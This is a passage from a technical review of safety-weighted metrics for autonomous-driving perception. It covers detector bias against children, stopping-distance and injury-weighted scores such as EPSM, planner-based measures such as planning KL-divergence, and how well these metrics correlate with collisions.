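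Small samples can also hide a gap. Li and colleagues report that three of the four specialist detectors no longer showed a significant age gap in rain, and suggest that rain may reduce bias. But their percentages are consistent with a sample of only 20 children in rain. PRNet's gap grew slightly in rain, from 20.4 to 21.7 percentage points, but was no longer statistically significant because the sample was small. Across all eight detectors, the average gap was 21.3 points in dry weather and 21.6 in rain.

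Splitting pedestrians by more attributes at once makes worst-group accuracy less reliable, because it creates more groups with fewer people in each. A tester can instead choose a few dangerous combinations of attributes in advance and collect images for those.

Synthetic images can cheaply provide exactly labeled test cases for subgroups missing from a test set. They also let testers keep a figure in the same place and change only the light or its body size, which photographs can't do. But generating more images of the same figure doesn't add more people to the test. The CARLA simulator had a catalog of 50 pedestrians, and the skin-tone comparison used one figure for each tone, with only the face and hands uncovered, so it is weak evidence that skin tone has no effect. The simulator also made cloudy scenes brighter at street level. Simulated images are useful for finding combinations that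 may cause a detector to miss pedestrians, such as small bodies in light fog, but measuring the miss rate requires photographs of real people.

### Research detectors and commercial vehicles

None of these studies tested the perception system of a commercial vehicle. According to a Georgia Tech news report on the 2019 study, Wilson and colleagues could not examine the industry's models or training data because neither is public. Li and colleagues chose YOLOX partly because Apollo, an automated driving system, uses a detector from the same family, but detectors with a shared design can have different training data and make different errors.

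A vehicle's cameras also record a pedestrian in many successive frames, and the vehicle may have lidar or radar. A detector that misses a child in one frame may detect the child in the next, or may keep missing the child for the same reason. The per-image miss rate of 43.89% therefore does not measure the chance that a car would fail to brake for a child. The studies also give no reason to assume that commercial systems are free of such a gap. Finding out whether they are would require results for each subgroup from the manufacturers, or tests of complete vehicles with child dummies.

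## Metrics that weigh an error by the collision it could cause

The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers while its system reacts plus its braking distance:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² travels 2.78 metres before braking and 12.06 metres while braking, about 14.8 metres in all. If a pedestrian steps into the road 15 metres ahead, the car stops just in time. If the detector runs ten times a second and misses the pedestrian in the first frame, the car travels another 1.4 metres before it brakes and hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. The table gives the impact speed for other distances and for longer runs of missed frames.

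| Pedestrian appears at | No missed frame | One missed frame | Five missed frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 36 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 15 m | no impact | 16 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 20 m | no impact | no impact | 19 km/h |
| 60 m | no impact | no impact | no impact |

Recall gives a missed frame at 60 metres the same weight as one at 15 metres, but the harm from a single missed frame peaks near the stopping distance. Weighting errors by closeness alone would give too much weight to the nearest misses. At 10 metres, the car would hit the pedestrian even without the missed frame, which adds only 4 km/h to the impact speed.

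### Detection quality, delay and collision relevance

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, combine several kinds of error into one score between 0 and 1. They first published the metric at a conference in 2020 and posted the paper online in December 2025, so the detectors in their test are old. The metric starts from two measures of detection quality:

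MODA = 1 − (misses + false alarms) / real objects,

MODP = mean IoU of the matched boxes.

For close objects, a badly fitting box lowers the IoU further. The score for a frame is then

score = (MODA + MODP)/2 × time factor × collision factor.

If the system also tracks objects from frame to frame, testers can average in a similar tracking score.

The time factor depends on how long the system takes to perceive an object after it enters the safety-critical area. The factor is 1 for delays of up to 0.1 seconds, then falls linearly to 0 when the delay equals the car's braking time. The car in the example brakes for 1.74 seconds, so a delay of 0.5 seconds gives a factor of 0.76.

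To find the collision factor, the tester predicts where the ego vehicle and every real object will be over the next 1.1 braking times. A missed object is critical if it comes closer than a safety distance taken from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules for automated vehicles. The factor is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it could cause minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a likely death. Only the worst missed object in a frame counts, so missing two pedestrians lowers the factor no more than missing one.

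In a scene from KITTI, the detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist on a collision course, so the safety score was 0. (Volk and colleagues had raised the recorded speeds to create the collision course.) They then compared three detectors in simulated scenes:

| Scene and detector | Precision | Recall | mAP | Safety score |
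|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, YOLOv3 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Motorway, Faster R-CNN | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Motorway, RRC | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Country road, YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Country road, Faster R-CNN | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Country road, RRC | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

On the motorway, YOLOv3 had a high precision of 0.82 but a safety score of only 0.14, though a tester could already have seen a problem from its recall of 0.23. The results for RRC are more informative. It found the fewest objects on the motorway but had the best safety score, because it found the most objects that could have led to a collision.

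On the country road, RRC scored 0.79 with a recall of only 0.14. The printed formulas can't produce a score that high. A recall of 0.14 with no false alarms gives a MODA of 0.14, so the average of MODA and MODP could be at most 0.57, and the two factors can only lower it. The calculation seems to leave out one of the scene's two objects, which is too far away to matter, but the formulas don't include this step.

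### EPSM: injuries and lanes

Some of the same researchers have since proposed a successor, *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025). It drops the time factor and the tracking score, because both correlate strongly with other parts of the metric, and adds the severity of the likely injury and the quality of lane detection.

Each object gets a criticality *C* and a severity *I*, both between 0 and 1. Criticality depends partly on the time to collision (TTC), the time until the paths of the car and the object meet:

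*C* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>3(TTC − 2.5)</sup>).

This formula gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four. A second formula covers near misses, a third covers vehicles behind the car, and the criticality is the highest of the three values. As printed, the near-miss formula gives a high value to anything predicted to pass close to the car, no matter how far in the future. A stopped car 200 metres ahead in the same lane therefore gets a criticality of 1.

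Pedestrians have their own rule because they can change direction abruptly. A pedestrian's criticality is 1 if the car is within the distance the pedestrian walks in four seconds, usually 5 to 6 metres. The pedestrian 15 metres ahead in the example is farther away than that, and for a pedestrian standing still the distance is zero. The rule gives no value when the car is beyond this distance.

For pedestrians, a statistical model of real accidents estimates severity from the car's speed and the person's age. At 50 km/h, severity is about 0.50 for an 8-year-old, 0.60 for a 30-year-old and 0.74 for an 80-year-old, because the same impact is more likely to seriously injure an older person. This is a reasonable way to estimate injuries, but it gives a missed child less weight than a missed adult, even though detectors miss children more often than adults.

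The weight *w* of a missed object is *C* × *I*, and detected objects presumably have a weight of zero. With the worst miss first, the object score is

*S*<sub>obj</sub> = 1 − (16*w*<sub>0</sub> + 4*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + …) / (16*c*<sub>0</sub> + 4*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + …),

where *c*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub> and so on are the criticalities of the same objects. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.6, and finds five cars with criticalities of 0.2. The score is 1 − 9.6/17.6 = 0.45. With equal weights, it would be 0.70. (The paper says to sort the weights in increasing order, but that would give 0.89 and defeat the purpose.)

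When only one object is in view, the division cancels out its criticality, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The score is then 1 − *I*, whether the object is critical or barely relevant. The metric was designed to distinguish a dangerous miss from a harmless one, but it can fail to do so on an otherwise empty road.

A power mean combines the object score with the lane score:

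*S* = 1 − [((1 − *S*<sub>obj</sub>)<sup>5</sup> + (1 − *S*<sub>lane</sub>)<sup>5</sup>) / 2]<sup>1/5</sup>.

The exponent pulls the combined score toward the lower of the two. A perfect lane score and an object score of 0.2 give 0.30, where an ordinary average would give 0.60. A last step adjusts the result for combinations of errors. For example, it lowers the score if the system has misjudged the lane and missed an object inside the lane it reports.

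Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 4,995 frames from DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated traffic. They chose 159 scenarios in which the ego vehicle has a collision. The detections came from a statistical model of a lidar rather than a real detector. The model missed objects at rates that depended on distance and added random errors to the bounding boxes. A similar model supplied the lanes.

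The average F1 score for objects was 0.974, while the final EPSM score averaged 0.552. That gap overstates the effect of weighting object errors, because a lane score averaging only 0.542 lowered the final score. The object score alone averaged 0.697. Individual scenarios are better evidence for the metric. In one, the system misses a car approaching from the left at a junction. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car gets closer, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

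The researchers controlled the errors, so this test shows how the score responds to a dangerous miss, but not whether a real detector with a higher score would cause fewer crashes. The comparison with the older metric, which averaged 0.510 on the same frames, is also doubtful. That metric builds on MODA, which the paper reports as 0.457, but the reported precision and recall imply about 0.95.

### Boxes that leave the near side uncovered

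A detector can find an obstacle but misjudge its position in a way that could cause a collision. In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) require a predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object. They measure coverage by intersection over ground truth (IoGT), the overlap divided by the area of the true box. Unlike IoU, IoGT does not penalize a box for being too large.

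The later version of the metric, which Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, multiplies IoGT in the camera's view by a distance ratio. For the nearest point of the object and its two outermost visible corners, the tester computes

min(1, true distance / predicted distance)

and takes the geometric mean of the three values. (The 2026 paper prints "max", but only "min" fits its explanation that the ratio cannot exceed 1.)

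If a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide has its rear 10 metres ahead, a predicted box of the right size has an IoU of 0.6 from above whether it is 1 metre too close or 1 metre too far away. The safety score is 1 for the close box but about 0.75 for the distant one, which makes the rear metre of the car look like free road.

Liao and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a detector could get a perfect score on the metric by placing every box directly in front of the bumper, which would stop the car from going anywhere. They recommended using the metric alongside accuracy metrics, and left open whether meeting their requirement makes the whole vehicle safer.

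They have since tested this in simulation by correlating detector scores with collision rates. The correlation was 0.699 for mAP and 0.806 for the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size and other properties. The new safety measure alone reached 0.814, hardly better than NDS, but averaging it with NDS gave 0.925. The 2026 paper doesn't report a margin of error or how many detectors were tested, so part of the improvement could be chance.

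The same paper introduces a graded version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. On a dataset recorded at a German junction, adding data from roadside lidar raised a vehicle's mAP from 57.0% to 67.5% with ordinary IoU, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% with the graded version. The graded increase was smaller because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far from the car, an error that ordinary IoU mostly hid.

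Liao and colleagues also used the graded measure to train SparseDrive, a driving model that learns perception and planning together. Its collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, but its NDS also fell by about one point. This is better evidence than a correlation, because only the training objective changed. However, nuScenes consists of recordings, so other drivers cannot react to what the model does.

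Support distance error also measures position from the car's perspective. Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021) define it in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* using two lines through the car, one along its heading and one at right angles to it. For each line, they subtract the shortest distance to the object's predicted outline from the shortest distance to its true outline. The support distance error is the larger absolute difference.

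If a parked truck's side is 1.5 metres from the heading line and the box puts it at 1.8 metres, the error is −0.3 metres, and part of the truck is uncovered. A box at 1.2 metres gives an error of +0.3 metres. Without the sign, the two errors count equally, although Liao and colleagues would accept the second. Deng and colleagues point out that a box protruding into the car's path can make the planner brake suddenly, and another driver may then hit the car from behind. The 2022 requirement does not cover this danger. A tester who keeps the sign can report the two kinds of error separately.

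Deng and colleagues at Waymo and Google checked their measure, support distance error, against collisions computed from the Waymo Open Dataset. They enlarged the ego vehicle by 80% to get enough collisions. Mean IoU was 0.903 when both the true shape and the detector's box indicated a collision and 0.904 when only one did, so it did not distinguish the two cases. Mean support distance error was 11.4 centimetres when both indicated a collision and 16.2 centimetres when only one did.

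They also built the error into average precision, requiring a match within 20 centimetres and weighting each object by one over its distance cubed, so an object 5 metres away counts eight times as much as one 10 metres away. The detector PointPillars trailed PV-RCNN by 72.0% to 79.7% on ordinary average precision but led by 81.7% to 80.8% on the new score. Ordinary average precision depends mostly on distant objects because there are more of them, and PointPillars is relatively strong at close range. *Contour Errors* (2025) applies a similar idea to tracking, where testers must decide which predicted object matches which real one.

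### Missed pedestrians in a segmentation map

A segmentation map doesn't put a box around each pedestrian, so testers must first work out which pedestrians the model has missed. In *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021) compute for each pedestrian the adjusted IoU that SegmentMeIfYouCan uses for neighboring obstacles. They then use distance data to check whether the pedestrian is in one of three nested zones, which extend 12.5, 25 and 50 metres ahead of the car. These are the emergency braking distance from 50 km/h, the normal braking distance, and twice the normal braking distance.

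They tested a network with a mean IoU of 83.5% on Cityscapes, using 50 synthetic images of 893 pedestrians.

| Area | Pedestrians | Missed completely | IoU of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 893 | 244 | 659 |
| Up to 50 m zone | 305 | 15 | 125 |
| Up to 25 m zone | 95 | 1 | 12 |
| Up to 12.5 m zone | 32 | 1 | 3 |

The network missed 27% of all pedestrians completely, but only 5% of those in the largest zone, so most of the misses posed no immediate danger. The result doesn't show that the network is safe at close range, because one miss among 32 people is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. The miss rate also depends on what counts as a miss. If the tester requires an IoU above 50%, the rate in the largest zone rises from 5% to 41%.

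The zones leave out reaction time. In the opening example, the pedestrian at 15 metres is outside the highest-priority zone, even though a missed frame does the most damage at that distance. Brüggemann and colleagues note that inside the 12.5-metre zone, the car can avoid an undetected pedestrian only by steering around them. They call the modeled zones placeholders and say that scientifically tested zones should replace them.

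Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?*, keep the ordinary IoU formula but multiply each wrong pixel by a weight:

weighted IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + weighted wrong pixels).

The weight on each wrong pixel combines five criteria: how crowded the area is, how uncertain the model is, how unusual the predicted class is at that place in the image, the time to collision, and the cost of the accident the error could cause. A weight of 1.5 on every wrong pixel lowers an IoU of 0.47 to 0.37.

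The first three criteria can make a fatal error look unimportant. Suppose the model confidently labels a lone pedestrian in the middle of the lane as "road". There is no crowd, the model's uncertainty is low, and "road" is the usual class at that place, so all three weights are low. The weights for time to collision and accident cost are high, but the final weight is an average of all five. The metric was designed to find unusual cases for further study, and it is sensible to look for those among uncertain pixels. A tester who wants to measure danger should probably use only time to collision and accident cost.

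### Braking, motion and the recorded driver

The dangerous zone depends on the road surface. If rain halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², the car in the example needs 26.9 metres to stop, and a single missed frame causes a collision with a pedestrian 27 metres ahead. A metric set up for dry asphalt would score that error as harmless. Volk and colleagues allow for weather in their braking formula but report results only for scenes without rain or snow. Brüggemann and colleagues assume dry asphalt throughout.

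Time to collision doesn't account for braking. With the reaction time and dry-road braking of the example, a car at 50 km/h must detect a stationary obstacle at least 1.1 seconds before they would collide. At 130 km/h, it needs 2.5 seconds on the dry road and 4.7 seconds on the wet road. Gamerdinger and colleagues cite thresholds of 1 to 4 seconds from the literature, so even a 4-second threshold would exclude some obstacles for which a car on a wet motorway must already brake.

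Predicting motion is harder than predicting braking. A child standing on the kerb is not on a collision course until they step into the road. The circle in EPSM is meant to cover sudden movements, but its size depends on the person's current walking speed. Brüggemann and colleagues leave out the paths of both car and pedestrian.

With recorded data, a tester can look up where everyone went instead of forecasting it. Deng and colleagues do this by default, using the actual movements of the car and the objects around it. But a person who could see was driving the car. If that driver slowed down or swerved for a pedestrian the detector missed, the car stays farther from the pedestrian in the recording, and the miss looks less serious than it would have been in a car that relied on the detector.

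### Does one safety score repeat the fault of the average?

A combined score can hide a fatal error, just as an overall miss rate can. A 30-second recording at ten frames a second has 300 frames. If one frame scores 0 because the detector missed a cyclist, and the other 299 score 1, the average is 0.997. EPSM's power mean prevents good lane detection from hiding a missed object within a frame, but it doesn't prevent good frames from hiding a bad one when scores are averaged over a recording. On DeepAccident, the average score was 0.552 and the minimum was 0.012. Testers need the minimum to find the dangerous scene.

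The weights also reflect judgments that aren't visible in the final score. Suppose two detectors are perfect in most of 100 frames and are scored only on the collision factor of Volk and colleagues. The first risks a pedestrian's death in two frames and scores 0.98. The second risks minor injuries in ten frames and scores 0.975. If the factor for minor injuries were 0.85 instead of 0.75, the second detector would score 0.985 and rank first. Volk and colleagues set these factors by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into steps, not from accident data, and they avoided stricter values so that the score wouldn't drop too fast.

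Even the verbal labels are a matter of choice. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while EPSM calls the same range "bad", although both describe it as a low probability of minor injuries.

Liao and colleagues go further and convert their score into a number of crashes, estimating that sharing data from roadside sensors could reduce collisions at a junction from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They assume a correlation of −0.8 between the score and collisions, and turn it into a slope using the random year-to-year variation expected in a collision count. That variation would exist even if every car had the same detector, so it can't show how much a better detector would help. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions and call for simulations and long-term field studies.

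A single score is still useful because a developer who trains hundreds of models needs some way to choose among them. The SparseDrive result also suggests that weighting errors by danger during training, instead of optimizing for plain accuracy, can help. But the score's inventors don't claim that it shows a vehicle is safe. Volk and colleagues write that their score guarantees nothing about the whole system, since prediction and planning matter just as much. Gamerdinger and colleagues say the same of EPSM, which covers only objects and lanes.

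For a safety argument, it seems better to report the parts of a weighted score separately. One useful figure is the share of pedestrians near the stopping distance whom the detector misses for long enough to cause a collision, at a stated speed and deceleration. Testers can compute it separately for children and adults, in rain and at night, and readers can check it without accepting anyone's weights. It still assumes that the car would have braked if it had detected the pedestrian and would not have braked for any other reason, which testers can check with planner-based metrics.

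## Metrics that ask whether an error changes the driving plan

Stopping-distance scores assume that the car would have braked for any pedestrian it detected. Planner-based metrics check this assumption by comparing two plans for the same scene, one that the planner makes from the true objects and one that it makes from the detected objects.

### Planning KL-divergence

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced planning KL-divergence (PKL). Their planner doesn't output a single path. For each future moment, it gives a probability to every position the car could be in. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such distribution is from another:

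D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln[*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)],

where *P* is the distribution planned from the true objects, *Q* is the one planned from the detected objects, and the sum runs over all positions *x*. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose the car can only brake or continue, and the planner gives these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when it receives all true objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian ahead, the probabilities change to 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15 nats. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind, the probabilities change only to 0.88 and 0.12, and the divergence is about 0.002 nats. Recall counts each error equally, as one missed object.

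To compute the PKL of a detector, the tester takes these steps:

1. Give the planner the map and the true objects from the past two seconds, and record its distribution for each quarter-second of the next four seconds.
2. Do the same with the detector's boxes.
3. Compute the divergence for each future moment and add up the results.
4. Average the sums over all scenes in the test set.

The planner is a neural network that Philion and colleagues trained on 1.2 million recorded trajectories from nuScenes, so it predicts where a human driver would go. It divides the surroundings into squares 30 centimetres wide, up to 60 metres ahead of the car. The position it rated most likely was on average 1.27 metres from the driver's recorded position. Philion and colleagues claim only that the planner is good enough to rank errors sensibly.

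PKL measures how much an error changes the plan, not how dangerous the error is. Suppose the road is clear and the planner assigns a probability of 0.1 to braking and 0.9 to continuing, but a falsely detected pedestrian changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is again 1.15 nats, although braking unnecessarily is usually less dangerous than hitting someone.

### The nuScenes detection score and human judgement

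Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which that dataset uses to rank detectors:

NDS = ½ × [mAP + average of (1 − min(1, error))].

The NDS combines mAP with five errors, measured only on objects the detector found: position in metres, size, heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a car is moving. If the errors are 0.3, 0.25, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15, subtracting each from 1 and averaging the results gives 0.72. With a mAP of 0.50, the NDS is the mean of 0.50 and 0.72, which is 0.61. A missed pedestrian affects the NDS mainly through mAP, which doesn't weight misses by distance or direction.

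*WorkIng* (2026), a test set of motorway work zones, still uses a version of NDS. It leaves pedestrians out of the night score because there are too few labeled examples, so a detector could miss every pedestrian at night without lowering that score.

When Philion and colleagues added artificial errors to the true boxes, PKL and NDS both got worse as the errors grew, though PKL was more sensitive to wrong headings. When they removed five vehicles from each scene, NDS stayed about the same whichever five were missing, while PKL got worse if the missing vehicles were closer to the car or moving faster. These priorities came from the planner, which had learned how drivers respond to other vehicles, so nobody had to program them into PKL.

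The researchers then asked online workers which of two sets of faulty detections in the same scene was more dangerous. They chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS ranked the two sets in opposite order. Of 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking. Even if each scene counts only once, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the preference is unlikely to be chance. But the result applies only to cases where the two metrics rank the sets differently, and every frame contained a false detection, an error to which PKL later proved especially sensitive. Some comments, such as reports that the car had hit something, also suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

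### Better scores at night

In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), who include two of PKL's inventors, computed PKL for all entries in the nuScenes detection challenge. The rankings by PKL and mAP had a correlation of 0.93 across all entries, but only 0.47 among those with a mAP above 0.45. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer choosing between good detectors, because almost any sensible metric can separate good detectors from very bad ones.

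The table gives results for MEGVII, a lidar detector, and MonoDIS, which uses only cameras. Lower PKL is better.

| Scenes | MEGVII, median PKL | MEGVII, mAP | MonoDIS, median PKL | MonoDIS, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.77 | 0.53 | 1.79 | 0.30 |
| Rain | 1.12 | 0.42 | 2.52 | 0.28 |
| Night | 0.30 | 0.37 | 1.22 | 0.08 |

At night, MonoDIS detected very little, yet its PKL improved. Guo and colleagues suggest that night scenes contain fewer objects, especially pedestrians, which makes planning easier. PKL also depends on traffic. MEGVII scored 0.20 in scenes with up to ten objects and 1.45 in scenes with 41 to 50. A tester who compared PKL by day and by night would wrongly conclude that darkness makes the detector safer. Comparing several detectors on the same night scenes is fairer, as is comparing each detector with an empty list of detections on those scenes. An empty list has a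 mean PKL of 54.6 on the whole validation set.

Guo and colleagues used medians for these figures to limit the influence of outliers. A safety test needs to include those outliers because they are the scenes in which an error changed the plan most.

PKL does have one advantage over mAP in that it scores only the boxes above a single confidence threshold, as a vehicle would use them. MEGVII's PKL was 0.77 with a threshold of 0.3 for cars, 1.35 with no threshold and 2.61 at 0.9. A developer can compare such scores to choose a threshold, but PKL weighs missed cars against phantom ones by how much they change the plan, not by how much harm they could do.

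### The object criticality model

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, proposed a metric that doesn't need a planner. Their object criticality model assumes that the ego vehicle and every object keep their current velocities. For each object, it uses the current distance *d*, the distance *r* at which the two will pass, and the time *t* until they do. The distance criticality is

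κ<sub>d</sub> = max(0, 1 − (*d*/*D*<sub>max</sub>)²),

where *D*<sub>max</sub> is a limit beyond which distance no longer counts. The formulas for κ<sub>r</sub> and κ<sub>t</sub> have the same form, with their own limits, and both values are zero if the object is moving away. The combined weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ<sub>d</sub>)(1 − κ<sub>r</sub>)(1 − κ<sub>t</sub>).

One setting in the paper uses limits of 30 metres for the current distance, 20 metres for the passing distance and 8 seconds for the time until passing. If the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s and a parked car is 24 metres ahead and 10 metres to the side, the current distance is 26 metres, the passing distance is 10 metres and the time is 2.4 seconds. The three values are then 0.25, 0.75 and 0.91, and the weight is 0.98. If the parked car is equally far behind, only the current distance counts and the weight is 0.25.

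A weight of 0.98 seems high for a car that the ego vehicle will pass with 10 metres to spare. The formula gives a high weight whenever any one of the three values is high, and an object on an exact collision course gets a weight of 1 no matter how far in the future the collision is. A car 20 metres ahead, moving at exactly the same speed as the ego vehicle, gets only 0.56, although its driver could brake at any moment.

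Safety-weighted recall uses these weights to divide the total criticality of the detected objects by the total criticality of all real objects. Suppose three cars have weights of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.25, and the detector misses the first. Ordinary recall is 67%, but safety-weighted recall is 0.85/1.83, or 46%. Reliability-weighted precision weights false alarms in the same way, so a phantom car in the lane lowers it more than one in a distant car park.

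Safety-weighted recall can overstate performance because its numerator uses the detector's estimated positions and speeds. If the detector wrongly put both of the cars it found on a collision course, each would get a weight of 1. The ratio would be 2/1.83, which the metric caps at 100%, even though the detector missed the most critical car. Using the true weights in the numerator as well would avoid this.

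Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors on cars in nuScenes under 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a match required the centres to be within 4 metres of each other, the ranking differed from the one given by ordinary average precision in 1,425 combinations. At 0.5 metres, it differed in 567. But many of these changes came from tiny differences in score. In one example picked for its large change in ranking, the detector with the best average precision scored 0.7895 and lost first place to one that scored 0.7903.

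### Where the two metrics disagree

Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared the object criticality model with PKL. They combined the model's weighted precision and recall into a single score, F1crit, by taking their harmonic mean. They considered only cars, and injected errors near the ego vehicle by adding phantom cars or deleting correct detections.

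In one scene, the ego vehicle turns right at a junction while two cars cross in front of it. The table gives the scores of two lidar detectors, PointPillars and SSN. Higher is better for F1crit and lower is better for PKL.

| Detections | PointPillars, F1crit | PointPillars, PKL | SSN, F1crit | SSN, PKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.955 | 3.673 |
| One phantom car added | 0.633 | 20.74 | 0.845 | 5.169 |
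| Nearest car deleted | 0.556 | 4.50 | 0.799 | 3.31 |

On the original detections, F1crit and PKL rank the detectors in opposite order. PointPillars reported two phantom cars almost directly in front of the ego vehicle, which lowered its F1crit but hardly changed the plan. After the researchers added a third phantom, its PKL rose to 20.74. They suspect that the three phantoms together forced a large detour.

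The last row shows a more worrying problem with PKL. Deleting the car nearest to the ego vehicle improved SSN's PKL from 3.67 to 3.31, because the plan happened to move closer to the one based on the true objects. SSN's safety-weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.720, which seems to describe the error better. We can't tell from one scene how often this happens, but a lower PKL doesn't always mean a less dangerous set of detections.

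The rank correlation between PKL and F1crit was only 0.32 across 894 scenes without injected errors. In scenes with at most four real cars, it was 0.60 when the researchers deleted cars and 0.20 when they added phantom ones. When they injected up to five errors into each of 100 scenes, PKL was more sensitive to phantoms and F1crit to misses.

Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both metrics, which seems reasonable because the criticality model, unlike PKL, separates misses from false alarms. But they compared the metrics only with each other, so we can't tell from their study which one better predicts a crash.

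### Dependence on the planner

PKL can't detect the danger of an error if its planner ignores the hazard. Suppose a planner barely reacts to a child in the road, assigning a probability of 0.15 to braking and 0.85 to continuing. Without the child, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90. The penalty for missing the child is then only 0.012 nats, about a hundredth of the penalty for the missed pedestrian in the first example, so a detector that always misses children would look almost harmless.

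This is a realistic concern for the 2020 planner. Its input has eight layers, three for the map and five that mark which squares were occupied at different times. None of them encodes an object's class, so the planner can distinguish a child from a traffic cone only by shape and movement. It also learned from ordinary driving, in which emergencies are rare, so underrepresented cases in its training data can distort the test of the detector. Guo and colleagues point out that the planner isn't given the intended route either, so at a junction it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right.

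Testing with a second planner could expose some of these blind spots, and a manufacturer could test with the planner from its own vehicle. The metric's dependence on the planner is then partly an advantage, because an error that matters to one car may not matter to another. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) takes this approach and uses each planner to determine which regions are relevant. But two companies' scores would no longer be comparable, and if a planner ignores children, the metric would still miss the detector's failure to find them.

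A plan can also stay the same while its safety margin shrinks. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes comparing a planner's internal costs instead of only its final output. In one of its examples, phantom objects close to the car changed those costs sharply but barely changed the planned path, so PKL changed little.

Many planners output only one path, with no probabilities. The KL divergence between two such paths is infinite if they differ at all. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL scores because they assume real randomness in the controller or the data. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) shows that if the tester blurs the paths slightly, the squared distance between them sets an upper limit on the divergence, so testers with such planners can measure the distance directly.

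Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, tried keeping every highly critical box, however low the detector's confidence in it. In one scene, this restored a bus that the usual threshold had removed, and the planned path became visibly safer. On average, though, the extra false detections worsened PKL from 79.0 to 81.4. Both averages are worse than the 54.6 for an empty list of detections. They come from only ten recordings, so a few extreme scenes may have inflated them, as may a fault in the setup.

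To measure safety itself, Ceccarelli and Montecchi propose checking whether the planned path overlaps the true positions of other vehicles during the next four seconds. This would also catch a planner that ignores a car in its input, which PKL cannot do. They caution that an overlap doesn't prove a collision would follow, since someone may still brake. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) uses a metric closer to average precision, but counts only visible objects that affect the plan.

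### Do planner-based scores predict collisions?

All of these scores are open-loop, so the detector's errors never change what the car does next. PKL assumes that the car gets no new observations for four seconds and that nobody reacts to it. In reality, the next frame may correct a miss, but errors can also build up. For example, the car may drift a little in every frame until it reaches a position the recording doesn't cover.

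Philion and colleagues reply that, over a short period, the score measures how well perception lets a car anticipate. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) accepts that open-loop tests provide no feedback and estimates the effort needed to avoid a collision after each error. Neither answer shows that cars with better scores crash less often.

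In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested this in closed loop, where the car acts on what it detects and the scene responds. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end. They then ran all 16 versions with the same planner, PlanT, on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. The planner-based metrics were the average and final distances between the path PlanT planned from the true objects and the path it planned from the detected objects. The driving score in the table combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

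| Metric | Correlation with number of collisions | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average precision weighted by heading | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Average distance between plans | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Final distance between plans | 0.653 | 0.703 |

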